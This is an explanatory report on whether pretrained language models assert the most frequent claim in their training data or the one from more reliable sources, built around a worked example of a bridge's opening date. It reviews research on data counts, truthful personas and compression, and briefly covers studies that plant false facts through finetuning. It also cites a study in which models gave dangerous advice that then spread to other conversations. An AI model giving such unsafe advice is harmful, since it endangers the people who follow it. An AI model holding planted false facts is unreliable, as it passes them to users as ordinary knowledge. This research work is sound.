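# Claim frequency versus source reliability in what pretrained language models assert

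## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from an enormous collection of documents, most of them web pages. These documents disagree about dates, doses, causes and much else. When someone asks about a disputed point, the model still gives an answer, and researchers do not agree on what determines which one. The model might give the answer that the documents repeat most often, the one that the more reliable sources give, or the one that fits best with the rest of the training data.

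Suppose thirteen documents in a model's training data give the year a certain bridge opened. Ten forum posts give 1931 (claim A), and three encyclopedia entries give 1934 (claim B), the correct year. Someone then asks the trained model when the bridge opened, without mentioning a forum or an encyclopedia.

A ratio of ten to three probably overstates the encyclopedia's share. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the six trillion tokens of pretraining data for an open model of the same name. Web pages make up 76.1% of those tokens, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%. These percentages don't measure the number of claims, since few of the web pages concern any given bridge, but they show how little of the text comes from an encyclopedia.

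### From documents to answers

Developers build a model in stages, beginning with pretraining. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum discussion, and has to predict what comes next. In this task, called next-token prediction, the model gives a probability at each step to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. A forum post with the date 1931 and an encyclopedia entry with the date 1934 go through the same procedure, and neither is labeled as true or false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the task as density estimation, in which the model comes to approximate the probability distribution of its training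 text.

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. Finetuning is further training that changes the same weights, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Companies finetune base models into chat assistants, and researchers also finetune models to plant a claim and study what happens to it. A prompt is the text a user gives the model when querying it, and it does not change the weights.

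A claim in an answer can therefore come from the weights or the prompt, and the two can conflict. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) used prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask what the capital is. The answer is "Warsaw" if the model follows its weights and "London" if it follows the prompt. Across 31 models, the larger ones relied more on their weights, though rewording the question alone could shift the balance by tens of percentage points. Texts within one prompt can also contradict each other, as search results often do. The bridge case is a conflict within the weights, which shows up when a model answers the same question differently depending on the wording. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces such conflicts mainly to contradictions in the training data. It lists only two notable earlier studies of them, compared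 with many on conflicts between weights and prompt.

Findings about prompts may not carry over to training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Copies that they had finetuned on 10,000 documents about a single false fact had no such text to point to, and acted on the fact as if it were ordinary knowledge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that models often abandon facts from a prompt when challenged, but usually keep facts from finetuning documents unless those facts contradict basic knowledge of the world. When someone asks about the bridge, the model can no longer consult the thirteen documents, and only their effect on its weights remains. The encyclopedias'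 standing can therefore influence the answer only if it made a difference during training.

### Frequency, reliability and cues

Claim frequency is the number of times a claim occurs in the training data, counted in documents or passages. For the bridge it is ten for A and three for B. The count is not adjusted for independence, so the frequency of A is still ten if all ten posters copied the date from one mistaken leaflet. It is well established that counts matter in some way. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that a model's accuracy on factual questions depends on how many relevant documents were in its pretraining data. But that study treated a document as relevant if it mentioned the things named in both the question and the answer, so the result doesn't show what happens when such documents disagree.

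Source reliability is how often a source's claims are correct. It depends on the source's record, which does not appear in the text itself. A source cue is anything in a document that hints at the source's reliability, such as a web domain, a named publisher, a formal style or correct spelling. A model is trained only on text, so it can respond to reliability only through these cues or through how well a source's claims agree with other documents. Cues can mislead, since a hoax may be well spelled and an accurate eyewitness account may be written entirely in lower case.

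*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) applies source credibility, a concept from research on human readers, to language models. Credibility is an audience's attitude towards the source of a message. Presumed credibility is the kind that rests on general assumptions about a type of source, such as that government agencies get things right. An audience can hold such assumptions about a source with a poor record, so credibility and reliability need separate terms.

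### Voice, weighting and inference

If the model answers 1934, it may only be imitating an encyclopedia. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model continuing a text can infer properties of the person likely to have written it, and that these properties then shape the continuation. A prompt written like a forum thread makes 1931 the more likely continuation, while one laid out like an encyclopedia entry makes 1934 more likely. Both are good predictions, but neither involves judging which date is correct for the bridge.

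Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested how far a model can adopt a character's voice without adopting the character's beliefs. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, whose contemporaries held that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that scores a statement as true or false from the model's internal activity, and scaled the scores so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1. Finetuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per figure made it identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but raised the scores of false beliefs from the character's era by only 0.05. A more thorough method of character training raised them by 0.12, so voice and belief are not completely separate.

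Source weighting means that a model learns more from a claim in its training documents, or asserts it more readily, because of the source cues that came with it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that a Wikipedia article is probably more useful than a post on the message board 4chan for predicting other text. A model might then internalise the article more, which means treating its content as true when answering related questions later. For example, a model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would direct a traveller looking for the tower to Rome. In the bridge example, weighting means that one encyclopedia entry moves the model further towards 1934 than one forum post moves it towards 1931. Simply learning more from formal prose would have the same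 effect, so weighting doesn't require any judgement about truth.

Truthful-source inference requires more of the model, which has to work out which sources tend to be right and base its assertions on them when the prompt names no source. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose how this could happen. They assume that no source is right about everything, so a general notion of truth would have to connect sources that are right about different subjects. They suggest that truthful sources share features, such as formality and agreement with certain facts, and that a model uses these features to group them into a "truthful persona". This persona would include the CDC, the American public health agency, but not the conspiracy site InfoWars. An encyclopedia's good record on rivers and chemistry would then count as evidence for the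 date it gives for the bridge.

Weighting and inference are easy to confuse because reliable sources mostly look reliable. They lead to different assertions when a source looks reliable but is often wrong. If a well-edited encyclopedia were regularly wrong about bridges, a model that only gives more weight to text in that style would still repeat its claims about them, while a model that had inferred which sources are accurate about bridges would not.

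### What each hypothesis predicts for the bridge

Frequency matching gives each rival claim a probability equal to its share of the training data, which here is ten thirteenths, or about 77%, for 1931. A user who always receives the most likely answer would get 1931 every time. Joshi and colleagues call something close to this the classic view of language models, in which they tend to produce the most frequent statement, true or not. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) uses frequency matching as a baseline. If each problem in the training data appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, a frequency-matching model gives each solution a probability of 50%, so a consistent preference for correct or wrong solutions needs another explanation.

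An answer of 1931 doesn't prove that the model ignored the source, because a model that weights sources could give either date. The encyclopedias' date becomes more probable once each of their entries counts for more than three and a third forum posts. With milder weighting, 1931 is still more probable, but its probability is below 77%.

Consistency is the degree to which a document agrees with the rest of the training data. If it determines which date a model asserts, the outcome depends on data beyond the thirteen documents. A 1932 newspaper story about construction delays, or toll accounts that begin in 1934, would favour the encyclopedias. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) suggests a less direct version, in which models learn which features of a text go with agreement elsewhere, and then learn more readily from new texts that have them. A model would then favour encyclopedic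 prose even if nothing else in the data mentioned the bridge, because such prose usually agrees with other documents. On this account source weighting comes from consistency, so the two explanations hardly compete. Consistency can still favour the wrong date, 1931, if the newspapers and guidebooks share the forum's mistake.

Truthful-source inference predicts 1934 if the encyclopedias are more reliable and the training data contain enough evidence for the model to detect this. But weighting and consistency can also produce 1934, so this answer alone does very little to distinguish the three explanations.

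### Why "assert", and why it matters

In this report, a model asserts a claim when it gives that claim as the answer to a prompt that asks for neither fiction nor a role. Anyone can observe this, whereas "believe" would add a disputed claim about an inner state. Even "assert" is a loose fit, because asserting something normally represents the speaker as believing it, as Zheng, Cao and colleagues note in *Assertion and Belief* (2026). Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), would grant chatbots only a rudimentary "proto-assertion". Researchers who write of belief often mean something modest by it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), for example, examines whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it does, and leaves the philosophical dispute aside.

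The bridge question bears on a larger claim, that learning to predict text leads a model to represent truth. Marks and colleagues give reasons to expect some of this. A model needs the method of multiplication to continue a worked multiplication of 347 by 28, and predicting text well in general takes factual knowledge. But a model that predicts forum posts well must also predict their mistakes. Joshi and colleagues start from this tension. Other researchers had already recovered the truth value of statements from models' internal activity, which is surprising if models only reproduce what is common. If a model asserts 1934 against a ten-to-three majority because it has learned that encyclopedias tend to be right, then truth plays some part in its predictions. If it asserts whatever is common, a truth probe may only be detecting how common a statement is. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge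 that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than belief.

### What the evidence can vary

To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers have to vary either how often a claim appears or which source it comes from, while holding the other fixed. Some methods separate the two better than others.

| Kind of evidence | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in real training data | Count, as it happens to differ from fact to fact | *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* |
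| Training from scratch on contradictory answers | The structure of the errors, at equal count and with no sources | Krestnikov |
| Finetuning with source tags | Source: how reliable the statements behind each tag have been | Krasheninnikov and colleagues |
| Finetuning on conflicting texts in different styles | Source cue, at equal count; in further tests, agreement with other texts | Li and colleagues |
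| Injecting false documents | Both: the number of documents and how reliable they appear | Slocum and colleagues |
| Labelling or upweighting sources in pretraining | The source label, or how often the model meets the source | |
| Naming sources in the prompt | Both: the source and how often its claim appears | Schuster and colleagues |

Schuster and colleagues come closest to the bridge case, since they can compare a claim that a social media user makes twice with a claim that a government agency makes once. However, they put the conflicting claims in the prompt and name the source beside each one, while the bridge question names no sources. Upweighting, which means showing a model documents from a chosen source more often than they occur in the raw data, has a different drawback, because it can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the count. If a developer shows the model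 each encyclopedia entry four times, three documents for 1934 become twelve, and if the answer then changes to 1934, frequency matching is enough to explain it.

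## What next-token prediction rewards

Part of the bridge question has an answer on paper, because the quantity that pretraining minimises has an exact definition. This quantity, the cross-entropy loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually occurs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* writes it as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

where p is the distribution of the training text, p̂ is the model's distribution and E is the average over texts. The loss reaches its minimum when p̂ equals p, so the perfect base model is an exact copy of the training distribution, mistakes included.

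For the bridge, let q be the probability that the model gives to 1931 when a document is about to state the opening year. Suppose for now that nothing earlier in the document hints at its source. The loss is −log q on each of the ten documents that give 1931 and −log(1 − q) on each of the three that give the correct year, so the average loss is −(10/13) log q − (3/13) log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 10/13, which is frequency matching, where the loss is 0.78 bits per document (using base-2 logarithms). On these thirteen documents, the loss penalises confidence in the correct year. A model that gave that year a probability of 95% would have a loss of 3.34 bits per document, more than four times as much.

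Training also tends to bring a model close to this minimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that if a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the loss, so further training should correct them. The paper also expects base models to repeat some of the errors in their training text, which it describes as "garbage in, garbage out".

### A mixture of sources

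A document's layout, spelling and subject usually reveal its source long before the date appears, and a good predictor uses them. Andreas illustrated this with an "incoherent encyclopedia" whose authors held contradictory beliefs. Given the start of an article, a language model trained on the encyclopedia could imitate that article's author. Samples generated without an opening to continue contradicted one another and, taken together, matched no single author's beliefs.

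The probability of a claim is therefore a mixture over the sources that might be writing:

p(claim | prompt) = Σ p(s | prompt) × p(claim | s), summed over all sources s

The first factor, the weight of source s, is the probability that a text beginning like the prompt comes from s. The second is the probability that s makes the claim. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a formula of the same form to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In their version, the hidden variable is a "concept" that runs through a whole document, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography.

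Claim frequency affects the prediction through the weight of each source. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the source's share of the relevant documents multiplied by the probability that it would produce a text like the prompt. If a forum and an encyclopedia are equally likely to produce such a text, only their shares matter. The forum then has a weight of 10/13, and 1931 has a probability of 77%.

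Now suppose the prompt looks like the first line of an encyclopedia entry, so that the encyclopedias have a weight of 90%. All of them say 1934 and none of the forum posts do, so 1934 gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 90%. The encyclopedias start from odds of 3 to 10, so reaching 9 to 1 takes a fairly distinctive opening, one that is thirty times as common in encyclopedias as on forums. The higher probability for 1934 comes only from matching the prompt's style to a kind of source, which doesn't require any estimate of how reliable that source is.

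The formula has no term for whether a claim is true. If 1931 were the correct year and the three encyclopedias were wrong, every term would keep its value, so the same model would still have the lowest loss.

A plain question such as "When did the bridge open?" may look most like text from a quiz, a list of frequently asked questions or a help page. It doesn't closely resemble a forum thread or an encyclopedia entry. The formula doesn't determine which sources most influence the model's response to such a prompt, so that has to be tested empirically.

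### What an ideal judge would conclude

Someone trying to determine the correct year from all thirteen documents would approach the task differently. Suppose this person knows that the year is either 1931 or 1934 and initially considers both equally likely. Suppose also that the documents are independent, and that a forum post is right 60% of the time and an encyclopedia entry 95% of the time.

Each document then multiplies the odds in favour of its date by the ratio of its chance of being right to its chance of being wrong. This ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for a forum post and 0.95/0.05, or 19, for an encyclopedia entry. The ten posts together contribute a factor of 1.5¹⁰, about 58, and the three entries contribute 19³, which is 6,859. Dividing the second factor by the first gives odds of about 119 to 1 for 1934.

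If forum posts are right 80% of the time, each one multiplies the odds for 1931 by 4, and the ten together multiply them by 4¹⁰, just over a million. The odds are now about 153 to 1 for 1931, even though an encyclopedia entry is still far more reliable than a post. The odds would be even at a forum accuracy of about 71%. Frequency is itself evidence, so a judge who cares only about the truth will sometimes accept the more common claim over the one from better sources.

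This holds only if the posters learned the date independently. If all ten copied it from one leaflet, the judge should count them as one witness.

| Accuracy of a forum post (or the leaflet) | Who copied | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Nobody | 119 to 1 for 1934 |
| 80% | Nobody | 153 to 1 for 1931 |
| 80% | All ten posters, from one leaflet | 1,715 to 1 for 1934 |
| 60% | Two of the encyclopedias, from the third | 3 to 1 for 1931 |

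Frequency matching gives 1931 a probability of 77% in every row, because the training data contain the same ten posts and three entries each time. To do better, a model would need to detect copies, for example from shared wording or mistakes.

The judge's odds depend heavily on the assumption that only two years are possible. If posters who get the date wrong could pick any of several years, ten of them would be very unlikely to pick the same one independently. With two equally likely wrong years instead of one, and forum accuracy back at 60%, the odds fall from 119 to 1 for 1934 to almost even. With ten wrong years, they are roughly 84,000 to 1 for 1931. In practice, such agreement would suggest either that the date is right or that the posters share a source, and the judge would have to decide which.

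### When the most common answer is the right one

Scattered wrong answers also explain why a model can be more accurate than any of its sources. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) considered a model trained on the answers of several experts. They proved that if every expert is equally likely to answer each question, the model with the lowest loss is the average of the experts, so it cannot score higher than the best of them. But they also proved that this average becomes a majority vote at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose its most probable output nearly every time, and that the vote can score higher than every individual expert.

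Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on records of chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. They attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data, since a vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes.

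The same effect occurs with facts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. After finetuning on paragraphs from 100 such experts, the small model GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, where the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed near the experts' 20%. The correct answer only had to be more common than any single wrong answer, not a majority, and the experts' errors were spread over many different answers.

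So a model that only matches frequencies can look as if it prefers the truth, and high accuracy on factual questions may not be a sign of truthful-source inference. The bridge is a harder case because its ten wrong documents all give the same wrong year. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people outside a field often share misconceptions, which makes a majority vote fail. They therefore consider a second route, in which experts write mostly about what they know. For two experts, they show that the model can outperform both only if, on balance, the expert who is more accurate on a question is also more likely to write about it. For example, lawyers might comment on the law more than other people do. The bridge does not meet this condition, because the less accurate group wrote more than three times as many of the documents.

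### Truthful personas

Two arguments suggest that training should make a model favour true claims more than their frequency alone would. One is the truthful-persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues, which depends on reliable sources forming clusters. If they do, learning one group of truthful sources is easier than learning a separate record for each. In the mixture formula, s would then stand for a group, and the important weight would be p(truthful group | prompt).

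Joshi and colleagues supported this with three kinds of experiment. They first gave a chat model questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful, before the model began answering. We would expect this if the model settles on a persona while reading the question, although the classifier might also be detecting how familiar the question was. They then finetuned the model on truthful answers to some questions, and it became more truthful on topics not covered in the finetuning. Finetuning on false answers had the opposite effect.

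In the remaining experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations written by simulated agents, using made-up operators that each had a true and a false interpretation. In some training sets, an agent that was truthful about one operator tended to be truthful about the others, while in other sets there was no such link. Only models trained on the first kind of data carried an agent's truthfulness over to operators they had not seen that agent use. The argument therefore depends on reliability being clustered in this way, and a truthful persona should not form where it isn't.

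How much does a model gain by tracking truthfulness? Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated it for a very simple case. Each training sequence contains two statements, such as a country with its capital followed by a politician with a nationality. With probability ρ both statements are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first statement can do no better than give the correct ending of the second a probability of about ρ. A model that compares the first statement with what it has memorised can tell which kind of sequence it is reading, and can be confident or unsure accordingly. When there are very many possible wrong endings, this lowers the loss on the second ending by

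H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is one full bit if half the sequences are truthful, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even the smaller gain was enough for a one-layer model to learn to separate true sequences from false ones when Ravfogel and colleagues trained it on data in which 99% of sequences were truthful. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. Its internal activity began to separate the two kinds of sequence only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time it became less confident after a false statement. When the training data contained no false sequences, this fully trained model never developed the separation. Ravfogel and colleagues, unlike Joshi and colleagues, gave the model no stylistic hints, so a model can apparently detect an untruthful text from its content alone.

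They also found the expected behaviour in Llama 3 8B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the probability of the correct answer in a third sentence was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports a stranger case. Just after giving dangerous advice, models gave yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies. Moving these answers alone to a new conversation made the models more likely to give unsafe advice there. Models evidently use even very slight cues to infer what kind of speaker they are continuing.

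The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event mentioned. The labels come from the dataset *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), where "certain-false" means that an event definitely did not occur. About 2.1% of the events had this label, and two such events occurred in the same article roughly twice as often as chance would predict. A newspaper that correctly reported that the bridge had not opened in 1931 would add to the count. The result therefore shows that denials cluster in articles, but it is little evidence about whether errors do.

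In the one-layer experiment, "truth" means the attribute that appears most often with each subject in the training data. The random errors are spread over hundreds of alternatives, so the correct attribute is always the most common. A model trained this way on the bridge documents might well treat 1931 as the true date and the encyclopedias as less reliable because they contradict it. Groups that share a mistake cause the same difficulty for truthful personas in general. Members of a conspiracy forum also agree with one another, and a model can learn them as a group as easily as it learns public health agencies.

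Even a model with a perfect representation of the truthful group would not have to use it. The loss still rewards the model for predicting 1931 in text from the forum, and for giving the truthful group only as much weight as the prompt supports. For a plain question, that weight could be anything from very little to nearly all. Joshi and colleagues' finetuning result shows that a little further training can raise it, which is useful for anyone building an assistant but does not show what the base model would have asserted.

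### Compression

The other argument starts from the fact that prediction and compression are two sides of one task. A text to which the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that lowers the average loss also shortens the stored text. Krestnikov sets out the argument in terms of minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the one that minimises the length of the account plus the length of the data once the account is given. For a collection of problems that each appear with an answer from a correct system and an answer from a false one, the total comes to

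both systems + a record of which system each answer follows + the answers, given the systems

The correct answers to a thousand multiplication problems all follow from one method, which a model has to store only once. If the wrong answers are random picks from sixteen possibilities, each takes another four bits to store, or 4,000 bits in all, and learning one doesn't help predict the next. A model with limited capacity should therefore learn the method early and the errors late or never. Claims about the world are less regular, but they also constrain one another. For example, someone who claims that a bridge opened in 1931 has to explain why its toll accounts begin in 1934.

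The argument holds only if false claims lack this kind of structure, but many have it. A coherent false rule is a single wrong rule applied everywhere, so its errors agree with one another. Krestnikov gives the example of multiplying out a(b + c) as ab + c. This rule is at least as short as the correct one and predicts every wrong answer that follows from it, so compression does not favor the correct rule. Conspiracy theories and outdated science resemble coherent false rules more than random errors. On this view, compression favors consistent claims, and it favors true claims only because they are usually consistent with one another.

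Isolated facts pose a different problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes "arbitrary facts", such as most people's birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If nothing else in the training data bears on when the bridge opened, 1931 and 1934 take the same number of bits to store, so the argument can't be used to predict which one the model will assert.

Answers that are easier to compress are not necessarily more probable. The training data contain both the correct system and the false one, and a model large enough to store both still reaches its lowest loss by matching their frequencies. Compression can favour the correct answers only to the extent that a model lacks the capacity or training to fit the false ones as well. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is also not guaranteed to find the shortest description. After testing these predictions,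 Krestnikov kept compression only as an interpretation of the results.

### When a source's record helps with other documents

Both arguments overlook an important difference between tracking a persona and weighting sources. Tracking a persona helps a model predict the rest of the document it is reading, while source weighting affects what the model carries over from that document to others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared Wikipedia and 4chan to make a point about this carryover.

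Suppose an encyclopedia and a forum disagree about many facts, and for each fact a third document, perhaps a local history, gives one of the two versions. If these third documents match the encyclopedia 90% of the time, a model that has learned this can predict their versions with an average loss of 0.47 bits each. A model that treats the two sources alike has to give each version a probability of 50%, for a loss of one bit. Learning which source to follow therefore reduces the loss by about half a bit per document, which could be a strong pressure over billions of documents. If the third documents matched each source equally often, there would be no reduction.

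Tracking a source's reliability helps a model predict text only if the model can recognise the source from its cues and the source's past accuracy predicts its future accuracy. Other documents must also cover the same facts, and the model must not have memorised those documents already. A model that has memorised a local history word for word, for example, gains nothing from an encyclopedia when predicting it. The incentive should therefore be strongest for facts that appear a handful of times. For very common facts, the model can learn the distribution of claims directly, and for facts that appear only once, there is no other document to predict.

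However, the reduction in loss comes from agreement with other documents. If the local histories had agreed with the forum 90% of the time, following the forum would have reduced the loss just as much. A source's track record of accuracy helps the model only where the rest of the training data is mostly right or makes independent mistakes. If many websites have copied a bridge's opening date from one leaflet, the loss can favour the wrong source.

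It is also uncertain whether training responds to this incentive. Each training step lowers the loss on the current documents, and that loss has no term for how well the model will learn from an encyclopedia entry later in training. Any tendency to learn more from reliable sources would have to arise as a by-product. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that finetuning can produce such a tendency for artificial source tags, though they had no conclusive explanation for it.

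## Counts of claims in real training corpora

Frequency matching is easiest to check when researchers have a model's entire corpus, the collection of documents it learned from. Some developers publish theirs, so anyone with enough computing power can count the documents that support an answer and see whether the model gives it. Nearly all such counts cover documents that support the right answer, but very few cover documents that support a wrong one, so they are less useful for understanding cases like the bridge than they first seem.

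### Documents that support the right answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted documents in five corpora: the Pile, the English part of ROOTS, C4, OpenWebText and Wikipedia. They used entity linking instead of searching for particular sentences, because a fact can be worded in many ways. Entity linking software finds names in a text and matches each to a database entry, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one person. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence as relevant. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

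A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To find out how often this happens, researchers read one document that the method had counted as relevant for each of 300 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. In 33% of cases the document contained enough information to answer the question, and in another 27% it contained something useful but not enough. The method's precision is therefore about 60% if partly useful documents count as relevant, and 33% if a document has to support the answer fully.

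Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on ROOTS, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

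When people answered a second set of questions given the background text, they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things are not simply harder. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents that mention the subject, or the answer, no longer predicted model accuracy, so it doesn't seem to be enough for the two names to be common separately.

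To test whether relevant documents cause the accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts and deleted every relevant document for those questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. They trained the model again from scratch on what remained. The new model did much worse on questions that had once had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few to begin with. This is good evidence that a model needs the relevant documents. But the experiment deleted reliable and unreliable documents alike, so it doesn't show whether some had influenced the model more than others.

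The number of documents that state a fact should matter because, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a rare fact produces few adjustments to the weights, and later training on more common material can overwrite them.

Kandpal and colleagues measured the amount of support for a claim, whereas frequency matching concerns its share. If ten documents say 1931 and three say 1934, the share for 1934 is 23%. With 1,000 and 300 documents the share is the same, so a frequency-matching model that had fully learned either set would be equally likely to answer 1934. The rise in accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found could mean that models learn a fact only after it appears many times in training, or that common facts face weaker competition from wrong answers. Their data can't distinguish these explanations because they didn't count the wrong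 answers.

### Newer counts

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern in a more open model, OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. For 1,197 facts, each in 12 languages, they counted the documents that contain both the subject and the answer. Once the model had trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, the proportion of facts it recalled rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that count (a correlation of 0.93). The link was weak after 41 billion tokens but already strong after 125 billion.

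Liu and colleagues also tried to predict from the count alone whether the model would recall a fact. For English, the best rule was to predict success whenever at least 108 documents contained the pair, and it was right for 82% of the facts. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate. In most other languages, the model recalled well over a hundred facts whose counts fell below the threshold, which Liu and colleagues attribute largely to transfer from English. A count in one language can therefore understate how much support a fact has in the whole corpus.

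A broader study, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), examined how well models recall scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve as a combined measure of model size and the corpus's coverage of the topic increased. At the bottom of the curve, models made up references from a template. Recall then improved steadily before levelling off. The curve explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models and also held for a wider set of 38, including closed ones. Larger models improved mainly on rarer topics. Kandpal and colleagues had extended a straight line to estimate that BLOOM would need over a quintillion weights to match people on rare questions, but an S-shaped curve gives little reason to trust that figure. A large enough model might well learn the bridge's correct date from three encyclopedia entries, though it might not assert that date.

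Frequency also seems to affect how a model stores a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared counts in Dolma and the Pile with the internal activity of the models trained on them. According to Liu and colleagues, it found that models are more likely to represent frequent facts in a simple, linear form. Truth probes often look for linear patterns, so they may work best on common facts.

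*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) comes closer to separating the effect of frequency from that of truth. It reports, using counts from the Dolma corpus, that models can treat two logically equivalent facts differently depending on how often the things mentioned in them occur there. Two equivalent facts are either both true or both false, so truth can't explain the difference.

### When a more frequent answer beats the right one

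In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) gave GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". They compared its answers with counts from the Pile, its training corpus. For each subject, they counted the documents that also mention each possible answer, right or wrong. They illustrate their hypothesis with an invented case in which a model names Toronto as the capital because "Canada" appears with "Toronto" more often than with "Ottawa". GPT-J made real mistakes of this kind. The numbers in brackets are counts of documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

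| Subject and question | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell, place of birth | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| *La Promesse*, country of origin | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Yutaka Abe, place of death | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs, owner | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. This share was 0% when the right answer appeared in nearly every document about the subject, and 95% when it appeared in almost none. Part of that rise is just arithmetic, because the rarer the right answer is, the more easily a wrong one can be more frequent. It is more telling that, even for the rarest facts, GPT-J's wrong answer appeared in about a quarter of the documents about the subject, which a random wrong guess would not.

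So GPT-J tended to favor words that often appear with the subject. But in the other 62% of its errors, the wrong answer was no more frequent than the right one, so the counts don't explain those errors. The most frequent candidate was also often correct. Kang and Choi tested a rule that always picks the candidate sharing the most documents with the subject. When they restricted the candidates to plausible answers, such as cities for a place of birth, the rule was right about 60% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-J.

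None of these counts measures claim frequency directly. Probably few of the 5,167 documents that mention both Bell Labs and Google state that Google owns Bell Labs. They are more likely to be about engineers who worked at both, or about industrial research. GPT-J may have answered "Google" even though more documents named Nokia as the owner than named Google.

A finetuning experiment suggests that models learn such pairings separately from claims. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, finetuned several models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton, using ten wordings for each. The models answered simple questions perfectly, but they gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". Llama 3 8B got only 39% of questions right when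 it had to combine two of the facts. It got 93% right when the training text conveyed the same facts indirectly, so that the right answer appeared with the subject no more often than other candidates did. If pretraining works similarly, a document that denies a claim, such as a post saying that the bridge did not open in 1931, could still make a model more likely to assert the claim.

### Popular answers and confident mistakes

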